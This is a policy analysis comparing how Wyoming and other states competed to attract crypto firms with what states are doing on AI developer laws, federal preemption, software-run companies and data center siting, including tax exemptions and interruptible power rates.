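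Montana has considered Wyoming's example alongside those of other states. At a meeting in April 2026, one presenter suggested a custody charter like Wyoming's SPDI, according to the Montana Blockchain and Digital Innovation Task Force's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Montana's banking commissioner, Melanie Hall, then asked Eric Peterson of Kraken which state's stablecoin rules Montana should copy. Peterson didn't name Wyoming, although Kraken has its headquarters and its bank there. He thought it was too early to choose a state but pointed to the model written by the state supervisors' association and to Delaware's additions to it. The task force planned to study Georgia, Delaware and North Carolina.

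Wyoming's lead has faded most clearly in property law. Its 2019 rules on who owns a digital asset were among the first in the country. In 2022, the two national bodies that maintain the Uniform Commercial Code approved their own rules, a new Article 12, and more than half the states have since enacted it.

Article 12 covers "controllable electronic records", which include most cryptocurrencies. Broadly, people control a record if they can use it, stop others from using it and transfer it. Buyers own the record free of anyone else's claim if they pay for it, gain control in good faith and don't know of the claim. A lender who takes control of coins as collateral has priority over one who only filed a public notice.

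Wyoming's law had similar aims to Article 12 but used its own categories. A national lender would rather work with one set of rules than two, so Wyoming's rules became less valuable as other states adopted Article 12. Under the uniform rules, the law of the District of Columbia applies to a token if neither its terms nor its underlying system names a state's law, so a state doesn't gain any tokens automatically by having good rules first.

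Going first also left Wyoming with definitions it now wants to change. Its code treats virtual currency as money, whereas Hall told Montana's task force that her state classifies digital assets as personal property. The law behind FRNT calls the token a virtual currency. In May 2025, Apollo asked legislators to revise the term so nobody could argue that Wyoming was coining money, which the US Constitution forbids states to do. He also wanted to distinguish FRNT from a central bank digital currency, a government-issued digital dollar that many Republicans oppose. Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican, had already compared the two, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Legislative committee dives into blockchain, AI in government and right-to-repair* (2025). The committee set up a working group to revise the state's categories.

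### The supporters' case

Supporters can fairly say that Wyoming has risked very little. The commission has spent under $2.2 million, which is less than $4 per resident. Stateside's *2026 Wyoming Legislative Session Wrap Up* (2026) reports a two-year state budget of $9.98 billion, so the commission's new $4 million appropriation is about 0.04 percent of the total. One employer on the scale of Citibank's card business would justify spending far more.

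There is also some evidence that these states gained influence in Washington. Chris Land, a lawyer for Senator Cynthia Lummis, told Wyoming's legislators in May 2025 that the GENIUS Act, then under negotiation, included provisions favorable to the state. He said they aimed to exempt Wyoming's token from federal regulation and to recognize SPDIs as eligible stablecoin issuers. Lummis might have worked on crypto without state laws to defend, but she would have had less to ask for. Wyoming gains money from these provisions only if issuers choose it, and they can also choose New York or a federal regulator.

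The strongest argument is that the benefits may come later, as they did with South Dakota's trust law. Wyoming now has bankers, lawyers and legislators who understand digital assets, and it would be ready if demand for full-reserve banks or state-backed tokens grew. By December 2025, Apollo had heard from more than a dozen states and territories interested in working together, and the 2026 act lets the commission make agreements with other states on using its tokens. Some states may issue their own tokens instead, and Voreacos reports that Delaware, Maryland, New Hampshire and North Dakota are considering it.

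Wyoming would also need a way to collect revenue from the industry if it grew. Delaware profits from its reputation because it charges companies every year. Wyoming has no income tax and has repealed its custody fee, so even if its crypto banks grew tenfold, the state would gain mainly from the people and offices they moved there.

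## Which patterns carry over to AI development?

Wyoming's bank charter let a firm get permission in one state and serve customers in many. States can't offer AI developers the same benefit, because nobody in the United States needs a license to train or sell a general AI model. Most state AI laws apply to models used in the state, so a developer that moves to a friendlier state must still meet California's and New York's requirements if it has users there. Similarly, a crypto firm in Wyoming still needs New York's approval to serve New Yorkers.

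### What a move would change

If a developer moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Cheyenne and kept selling its chatbot nationwide, California's main law for developers, SB 53, would still apply. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, sets no condition about where a developer is based. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 may therefore reach companies outside California. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York, and Colorado's law covers anyone who does business in Colorado. The move would change little, except that the developer's employees would avoid California income tax and those working in Wyoming might lose the protection that SB 53 gives whistleblowers.

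The three questions from the older precedents help explain why a lenient AI law attracts so little. A developer gets no special status from its home state that other states could honor. Firms can also benefit from leniency without moving. Texas's light rules apply to AI used in Texas, whoever made it, so a San Francisco developer benefits as soon as it has Texan customers. Unlike Delaware, Texas doesn't charge companies for being governed by its law.

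The third question, who is harmed by a bad rule, has a more encouraging answer for AI than for credit cards. If a state lets employers use faulty hiring software, most of the people harmed are residents who can vote. That is less true of the disasters SB 53 addresses, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with a model's help, because the victims could live anywhere.

A friendly state might have more to offer a developer that uses a powerful model only inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of this internal use, but it is unclear whether California could enforce this against a company with no offices or customers there. Few developers are in that position for now, because developers pay for training largely by selling access to their models.

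### Five state laws

SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act both cover "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 58 days. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

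These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours.

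New York also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency behind the BitLicense, will administer the law and charge large developers for its costs. Developers only have to file the statement, whereas crypto firms had to wait for the department's approval.

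Governor Kathy Hochul signed a harsher version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million in computing spending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold instead and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. New York thus moved closer to the rules of another strict state, which makes compliance cheaper but gives developers no reason to relocate.

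Colorado regulates decisions rather than models. Its 2024 law required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as lending and hiring. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced it in May 2026 with duties that mostly concern notice and review. A company that uses software to help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or similar opportunities must tell people so. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. It must also let them correct their data and request a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Software makers must document a system's uses and limits for their business customers.

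The Colorado law has no size threshold, but the maker of a general chatbot can largely avoid it by not marketing the chatbot for such decisions and by prohibiting that use in its policy. The law also exempts many health care companies and makes allowances for lenders and insurers that already follow other rules. Holland & Knight (2026) found that these protections were missing or underdeveloped in the 2024 law.

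Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who does business in the state, sells a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there. It bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Showing that a system treats groups differently isn't enough to prove intent. Utah's 2024 law mainly requires businesses to tell customers, in some situations, that they are dealing with generative AI.

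| Law | Whom it binds | Threshold | Highest civil penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with no test of location | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
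| Colorado SB 26-189 | Makers and users of decision software doing business in Colorado | None | Generally $20,000 per violation, under the state's consumer protection law | January 2027 |
| Texas | Anyone doing business in Texas or whose AI is used there | None | $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured, or $40,000 a day if it continues | January 2026 |
| Utah | Businesses using generative AI with consumers | None | $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 for defying an order | May 2024 |

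The penalties for frontier developers are too small to make any of them relocate. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the $1 million maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and the leading developers have much higher revenue. The penalty also depends on the violation's severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so most fines would presumably be smaller.

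### Who checks the developers?

Nevada relaxed its limits on Fortress Trust after accepting the firm's own reports. The frontier laws have a similar weakness. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, tests its own models and sends the state summaries of its findings on internal use. It must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to hire any. The state can punish false statements, but it has to discover them first.

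Illinois tried to fix this in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). An outside audit would probably have exposed Fortress's missing cash. Auditing AI is harder than counting coins, because auditors have no settled method for measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

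States have also provided few staff to enforce these laws. Colorado's law covers much of the state's hiring, lending and housing, but the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of an employee in the first year. Wyoming budgeted for two additional bank supervisors when it created the SPDI.

Attorneys general have so far acted mostly under laws that predate AI. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts under general bans on unfair and deceptive business practices, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). California had subpoenaed the company in September as part of an investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,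 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

In November California sued too. The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The suits repeat a pattern from crypto, where states used ordinary securities law to act against BlockFi and Celsius on behalf of their own residents. Moving to another state would not have protected OpenAI from most of these suits.

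### Who used the AI sandboxes?

Utah and Texas created regulatory sandboxes for AI. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that relaxes particular state rules for a company while it tests a product. Texas lets approved companies test AI for up to 36 months without some of the licenses and approvals they would normally need, and does not enforce the waived rules against them during that time.

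Utah had signed agreements with at least two companies by January 2026. One, ElizaChat, offers a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Another, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, and its agreement required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Texas must report the number of participants in its sandbox to the legislature every year, but the sandbox opened only in January, so its first full year has not ended.

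Utah's program has only two users, but that is more than Wyoming's financial sandbox had after six years. This may be partly because Wyoming required firms to be based in the state, while Utah accepted Doctronic, a New York company. States also decide who may practice medicine or therapy, so Utah could remove an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped the products of both companies in its program. A payments company in Wyoming's sandbox would still have faced federal anti-money-laundering law.

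For the same reason, a sandbox can do only so much for the largest developers. They don't need a state license to reach their customers, so they have little to ask for. Doctronic's waiver also applies only within the state that granted it. To renew prescriptions in Colorado, it would need Colorado's permission.

### Do AI companies move?

AI companies have sometimes warned that regulation would drive people away. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He gave other reasons, including that the bill regulated models based on their size rather than how people used them, but the warnings can't have helped the bill. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, and Anthropic, one of the developers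 it regulates, supported it.

A year after Kwon's letter, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the attorney general blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had told the attorney general the company would not threaten to leave if sued. The two sides were negotiating over control of a charity's assets, not over an AI law. State officials had power because the charity held its assets in California and was incorporated in Delaware, and moving OpenAI's staff would not have removed either state's claim.

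Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026, when Colorado's first AI law was still due to take effect in June. The company announced the move without giving a reason, so the move is weak evidence about the law's effects. Colorado's rules would also still cover any business Palantir did there. No leading developer is known to have moved its research staff because of a state AI law.

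Companies have better ways to respond to state laws. The makers of Ash, a therapy chatbot, blocked users in Illinois after the state banned AI therapy in 2025, much as Kraken had left New York over the BitLicense. A small company can realistically do this when one state bans its product, but a large developer is unlikely to give up California. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued states instead. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that helped to shape Wyoming's DUNA law, has funded a political group that wants one national AI standard in place of state rules.

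AI companies have strong reasons to stay in California. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state and said that Bay Area companies had received more than half of global venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024. California also had 15.7 percent of the country's AI job postings that year, ahead of Texas with 8.8 percent. A researcher who leaves one San Francisco laboratory can join another without moving, so a company that left for Wyoming would have to pay people extra to follow it.

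A California law unrelated to AI probably helped to create this advantage. Since the 19th century, the state has refused to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because people carried knowledge from one firm to the next. Other researchers have questioned how much the rule mattered. If Gilson is right, a state can attract an industry through its laws, but it may take decades, and the useful law may be one that individual companies would rather not have.

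An AI developer could open a headquarters in Cheyenne, as Kraken did, and leave most of its staff where they were, but it would gain little except lower taxes for the few who moved.

### Washington changes sides

Federal agencies mostly resisted the crypto-friendly states until 2025, but with AI the federal government opposes the strict states. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at what it called "50 discordant" state regimes. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones by March 11, 2026. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that Colorado's law was the only one the order named.

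An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. That takes Congress or an agency it has authorized, so the administration needed constitutional arguments. It got its first chance to make them in April 2026, when xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 law. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the Justice Department's decision to join the case as the first federal move against a state AI law under the order.

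xAI argued that the law would force it to change what its models say to suit the state's views, in breach of the First Amendment. It also relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively. The Justice Department made a different argument. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit* (2026) says that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

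The Commerce Clause argument matters most for competition between states, since it could stop California or New York from regulating developers based elsewhere. But the Supreme Court weakened it in 2023 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. If a state can set conditions on pork sold to its residents, it can probably set some on chatbots too, although a rule about how a company uses a model internally, outside the state, would be harder to defend.

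The courts have not decided the Colorado case. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a pause that the parties had requested. Colorado may not penalize violations that occur before the 15th day after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The pause also depends on the attorney general writing rules for the law or its successor, according to Baker McKenzie. The governor signed the successor on May 14. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on the rules for October 26 and that enforcement was still on hold that month.

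The pressure that led to Colorado's weaker law began within the state, though the lawsuit surely added to it. The governor signed the 2024 act with stated reservations, and local employers and technology companies wanted changes from the start. Legislators postponed the act in August 2025, before the executive order existed.

The administration has since supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view without making it a party (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The administration has also put pressure on friendly states. In February the White House told legislators in Utah, a Republican state with its own AI sandbox, that it opposed a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans.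 The bill did not become law.

### Where preemption stands

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links it to the same campaign against state rules.

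In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The ban would probably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Colorado's law might survive, because it regulates the use of AI in decisions about people.

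Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

The AI drafts suggest that federal law may borrow from state law, as it did with stablecoins. The House draft's duty to disclose catastrophic risks is similar to the core of SB 53. But the GENIUS Act kept states as supervisors of smaller issuers, whereas the AI drafts would mainly take powers away from states. A state whose appeal was its lack of frontier rules would also lose its advantage, because no other state would have such rules either.

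Crypto firms needed things that only the federal government could give, above all a Federal Reserve master account and, for many custodians, the SEC's recognition. AI developers need less from it, because they mostly get chips, electricity, staff and customers from private companies and people. The Food and Drug Administration can block some medical products and federal agencies are large customers, but a developer can release a general chatbot without asking either. This is why the administration has had to put pressure on states through lawsuits and grants. A federal power to block unsafe models would be AI's first real equivalent of the master account. A friendly state could then do little to get a model past federal reviewers, just as Wyoming could do little to get Custodia an account.

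### Companies run by software

Company law is one part of the crypto experiment that might carry over directly to AI. An AI agent, meaning software that can carry out tasks by itself, can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, but a company can. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that existing law already lets software control a company.

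In Bayern's method, a person forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, which commits the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides. The person then withdraws, leaving a company with no members that still owns property and makes contracts as the program directs. Under the model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC without members normally dissolves after 90 days. But the operating agreement can change many of the statute's rules, and Bayern argued that the 90-day rule is one of them.

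Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI regulation, replied that legislatures never meant to allow companies without people, and that courts would not let a private agreement create one. He may be right about an LLC with no members, but his argument matters less in practice. The creator can stay on as a passive member and promise to follow the software, which achieves nearly the same result with much less legal risk.

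Wyoming deliberately went part of the way toward letting AI agents operate through a legal entity when it let an algorithm manage a DAO LLC. The DUNA suits a single agent less well, because it needs at least 100 members and an agent probably can't count as a member.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that software-run companies would do best at crime, since the threat of prison can't deter a program. He also thought states could not stop these companies by acting alone, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they charter. If one state banned software-run companies, new ones would form elsewhere and existing ones could cheaply move their legal home. His argument about the limits of state action has become stronger since March 2025, when the Treasury stopped enforcing its ownership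 reporting rule against domestic companies.

LoPucki may overstate how much a criminal program would gain from having a company. Such a program can already hold cryptocurrency, which needs no legal owner, and victims can at least sue a registered company. But they could recover only what the company owned. Its creator might not be liable unless a court found that the creator had been negligent or had used the company to commit fraud.

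Some states have tried to settle the matter by denying AI legal personhood. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, each with similar bans for things like animals or bodies of water. These laws largely don't cover Bayern's method, in which the LLC is the legal person and the software only directs it. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 comes closer to covering it. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

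Even Ohio's approach would have trouble with a company formed in Wyoming. Wyoming's law would normally govern that company's internal management, so Ohio might have to accept a manager that its own companies could not appoint. Ohio could still hold the company liable for harm in Ohio, and could perhaps pursue the people who set it up. Wyoming's offer is the only one in AI that works like a Delaware charter, because a company can use it without moving and other states would largely have to respect it. A state could also charge for it, though nobody yet knows how many people want a company of this kind.

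### Likely, doubtful or unlikely

| Pattern from crypto | Does it carry over to AI development? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A firm uses one state's permission to serve the whole country | Unlikely | State AI laws follow users, and developers need no charter |
| Friendly laws attract headquarters | Unlikely | Staff and investors are concentrated in California |
| Few firms use a sandbox | Likely | It helps only where a state rule blocks the product |
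| Supervisors rely on what firms tell them | Likely | Developers assess their own models, though Illinois requires audits |
| States act for residents against firms based elsewhere | Likely | Ordinary consumer law already reaches developers |
| Federal agencies withhold something firms need | Doubtful | No general federal approval exists, though the Senate draft would create one |
| Congress borrows ideas from state laws | Likely, if it acts | The House draft resembles SB 53 |
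| A new company form works in other states | Doubtful | Courts would probably respect its management rules, but not always its protection from liability |

The sandbox label is based on little evidence, and a few dozen agreements in Texas would be enough to change it. Those agreements would most likely come from health care, because state licensing determines much of what an AI doctor or therapist may do.

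## Which patterns carry over to data center siting?

Crypto mining is a better guide to data centers than crypto banking, because a mine is a data center that does one job. Mines and other data centers need land, a lot of electricity and neighbors who tolerate them. In 2023 Arkansas protected mines from local rules, and a year later it withdrew part of that protection because residents complained. In 2026 several states that had tried to attract data centers similarly changed course, including Texas, which had given them one of the most expensive tax breaks in the country.

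### Mines and their neighbors

A bitcoin mine consists of thousands of computers guessing numbers, and the first miner to find one that fits the network's rule earns new coins. As more miners join, the network makes a valid number harder to find, so miners use more electricity to earn the same number of coins. They therefore look for the cheapest power, and they need few employees once the machines are running.

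Plattsburgh, a small city in northern New York, had a fixed monthly quota of cheap hydropower. In the cold winter of 2017 to 2018, crypto mines helped push the city's use above the quota. The city had to buy extra power at market prices, and residents' bills rose. In March 2018, the city stopped approving new mines for 18 months. Economists Matteo Benetton, Giovanni Compiani and Adair Morse estimated in an early version of *When Cryptomining Comes to Town* that mining raised bills across upstate New York by about $240 million a year.

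New York State followed in November 2022 with a two-year pause on air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that run a mine on the same site. A mine that bought its electricity from the grid could still open. *New York’s cryptomining law spotlights industry’s massive energy use* (2022) pointed out that the law did not apply to two existing gas-fired mines, and that a slump in the bitcoin market had made new ones unlikely anyway. According to Blockworks' *New York Passes Bill Restricting Carbon-fueled Crypto Mining Operations*, a crypto trade group had warned that good jobs would go to other states, but the slump makes that prediction hard to test.

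The law also ordered the state's environmental agency to study mining by November 2023. A month before the pause ended in November 2024, the agency still had not produced the study, according to *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the gas-fired mines. The agency did not publish a draft until the summer of 2025. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) reports that the draft identified 11 operations and estimated their emissions at the equivalent of three million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. The agency had to assume that all of them ran at full capacity, because miners don't have to report how much electricity they use.

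Greenidge, one of the two existing gas-fired mines, shows how hard it is to close a plant that is already running. New York refused to renew its air permit in 2022, but Greenidge kept operating while it fought the decision. In November 2025 the state settled the dispute and let the plant run for at least five more years if it cut its emissions (French and Zhang, 2025, *Hochul administration approves permit deal for gas-powered cryptocurrency miner*).

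Arkansas and Montana tried to attract crypto mines. The Arkansas Data Centers Act of 2023 barred local governments from imposing stricter rules on mines than on other data centers, and barred utilities from charging mines discriminatory rates. Mines opened near homes, where their cooling fans ran day and night. In May 2024 the governor signed two laws that restored some local control, required mines to reduce their noise and get a state permit, and restricted foreign ownership.

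Montana's "right to mine" law, also passed in 2023, bars special electricity rates for mines and limits zoning rules aimed at them. In 2019, Missoula County had confined new mines to industrial areas and made them pay for new renewable power. The Montana law has lasted longer than the Arkansas one, perhaps because fewer mines have opened close to homes.

### Power that a utility can switch off

Wyoming offered crypto mines cheaper electricity on the condition that they give it up when other customers need it. Black Hills Energy, the utility that serves Cheyenne, introduced a Blockchain Interruptible Service Tariff in 2019. A utility has to own or buy enough capacity for its busiest hours. If a 100-megawatt mine shuts down for the 200 busiest hours of the year, it loses 2.3 percent of its running time, and the utility doesn't have to build a plant to serve it.

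Bitcoin mines can earn a lot by cutting their power use when the grid is strained. In August 2023, during a Texas heat wave, the mining company Riot received about $31.7 million in credits for doing so, more than the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. Critics saw this as paying a company to stop causing a problem. But the grid operator also pays power plants to stand ready, and a customer that can shut down within minutes provides much the same service.

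Wyoming's miners wanted more utilities to offer interruptible rates. In May 2025 the co-founder of 44 West Mining told a legislative committee that his industry needed clearer guidance on how interruptions would work, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office. The president of Crypto-Knight Hosting said constraints from the cooperatives that transmit power were an obstacle to growth. The committee then requested a bill requiring every power provider with a service territory in the state to offer an interruptible rate. One committee member, Representative Lee Filer, is a co-founder of Crypto-Knight, so he stood to gain from the bill.

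AI data centers can also use interruptible power rates, but less easily than crypto mines. A mine that stops loses only the coins it would have earned. An AI data center of the same size holds far more expensive chips, so each idle hour costs more, and chatbot users notice an interruption at once. Model training is easier to pause. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), researchers at Duke University estimated that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly use at the right times. That makes interruptible power one of the more useful ideas in the mining laws.

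### A mine near a missile base

MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land in Cheyenne in 2022 and built a mine there. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls some of the country's nuclear missiles. MineOne did not notify the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, and the committee learned of the purchase from a tip. On May 13, 2024, President Biden ordered the company to remove its equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120.

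Custodia could keep operating without a Federal Reserve account, but MineOne was ordered to leave, and Wyoming's friendly laws made no difference. Still, the order applied to one foreign owner and one location. CleanSpark, an American mining company, had agreed to buy the site a few days before the order.

### From "right to mine" to "right to compute"

The Satoshi Action Fund, a bitcoin lobbying group, promoted the laws in Arkansas and Montana. In April 2025 Montana passed a broader law, the Right to Compute Act. It lets government restrict the lawful ownership or use of computing resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts use a similar test for laws that limit free speech.

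The two ideas share some promoters. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, sponsored both Montana laws. The Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, campaigned for the second one. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative legislators, has since adopted its own version of that law.

The two laws would probably affect local planning differently. The mining law bars officials from using particular rates and zoning rules against mines. The compute law covers any restriction on computing, so a developer could argue that a county breaches it by refusing to approve a data center. But a county that limits noise or water use for every industry could reply that it isn't regulating computing. If the courts accept that reply, the compute law will protect data centers less than its name suggests.

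Some mines became AI data centers without help from such laws. A developer can wait years to connect a large new site to the grid, but a mine already has a connection. Core Scientific, a miner that went bankrupt in 2022, now converts its sites for CoreWeave, an AI cloud company that also began as a miner. Galaxy bought the Helios mine in Texas and leased its power to CoreWeave. IREN, another miner, signed a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft in November 2025 for a Texas site.

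Texas, which had been friendly to mines, therefore has many of these conversions. But TeraWulf is also converting a mine at a former coal plant in New York. The state's 2022 pause did not stop that mine, which ran on grid power. Greenidge wants to convert its mine too. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (2026) reports that the company renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power in July 2026, after its revenue fell by a quarter in a year, and asked for 200 more megawatts from the grid.

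### A building can't change its charter

A state can offer a data center site on its own authority, because the data center doesn't depend on recognition by other states. Someone in New York can use a chatbot that runs in Texas without either state having to honor the other's rules. To accept the offer, the company has to build in the state.

A company's bargaining position weakens once it has built a data center. Paxos and BitGo could apply to exchange their state charters for federal ones without moving their offices, but the owner of a billion-dollar data center has no similar way to leave a state's control. The economist Raymond Vernon called this problem the obsolescing bargain in 1971, when he wrote about mines and oil fields in poor countries. A government offers generous terms to attract an investment and is then tempted to change them, because the investor can't take the investment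 away.

Washington State began exempting rural data centers from sales tax in 2010 and later extended the exemption to the counties around Seattle. Legislators have since ended the exemption for replacement servers, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year (Robinson 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). But servers need replacing every few years, so a company that dislikes the new terms can put its next generation of chips somewhere else.

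Residents bear much of the cost of a data center, and they vote in the place where it is built. In 2024 Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) published a study of the state's data center market, the largest in the country. It found that a typical building of 250,000 square feet needs up to 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 full-time workers afterwards. It also estimated that a typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, after inflation, mainly because of data center growth. The commission was less concerned about water, since most of the buildings used no more of it than a large office building does.

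In the Virginia localities with established data centers, the industry supplied up to 31 percent of local revenue. So a county may welcome a project while people elsewhere in the state pay for the power lines.

People in other states also pay some of the cost. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants to be available in future years and passes the cost on to customers throughout the region. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centers, including planned ones, had added $9.3 billion to the cost for the year starting in June 2025. Families in New Jersey can't vote in Virginia, just as Minnesota's cardholders couldn't vote in South Dakota. But Virginians pay too, which gives their legislators a reason to act that South Dakota's didn't have.

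### What the tax exemptions cost

States have competed for data centers mainly by waiving sales tax. If a company fills a building with $1 billion of servers and the tax rate is 6 percent, the exemption saves it $60 million, and a similar amount each time it replaces the servers. Robinson estimates that about 38 to 40 states have such exemptions. Any state can match them, as with Kentucky's tax break for crypto mines.

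Legislators often set no limit on the total value of data center tax exemptions, so the cost grows with the industry. Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, reported in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year. Texas had raised its estimate of the 2025 cost from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. Cobler and Mahajan (2026) reported in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* that by April 2026 the Texas exemption was costing more than $1 billion a year and would soon be the most expensive of its kind in the country.

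Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas' multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing* that Texas had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified for the exemption and found six out of compliance. If auditors picked those 20 at random, the result suggests that about 40 of the 138 are out of compliance, but they may have started with the doubtful cases. Auditing a data center should be easier than auditing a custodian like Fortress Trust, because an auditor can count a building's employees and read its invoices.

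JLARC found that Virginia waived $928 million in fiscal year 2023. It calculated that the exemption had brought in 48 cents of state revenue for each dollar waived. Whether the state lost money overall depends on what companies would have done without the exemption.

### When does an exemption pay for itself?

Suppose a state waives sales tax S for a new data center and gains other net revenue R from the site, such as income tax minus the cost of public services. If the company came because of the waiver, the state gains R and gives up no sales tax, because without the waiver there would have been no sale to tax. If the company would have come anyway, the state loses S, because it would have received R regardless.

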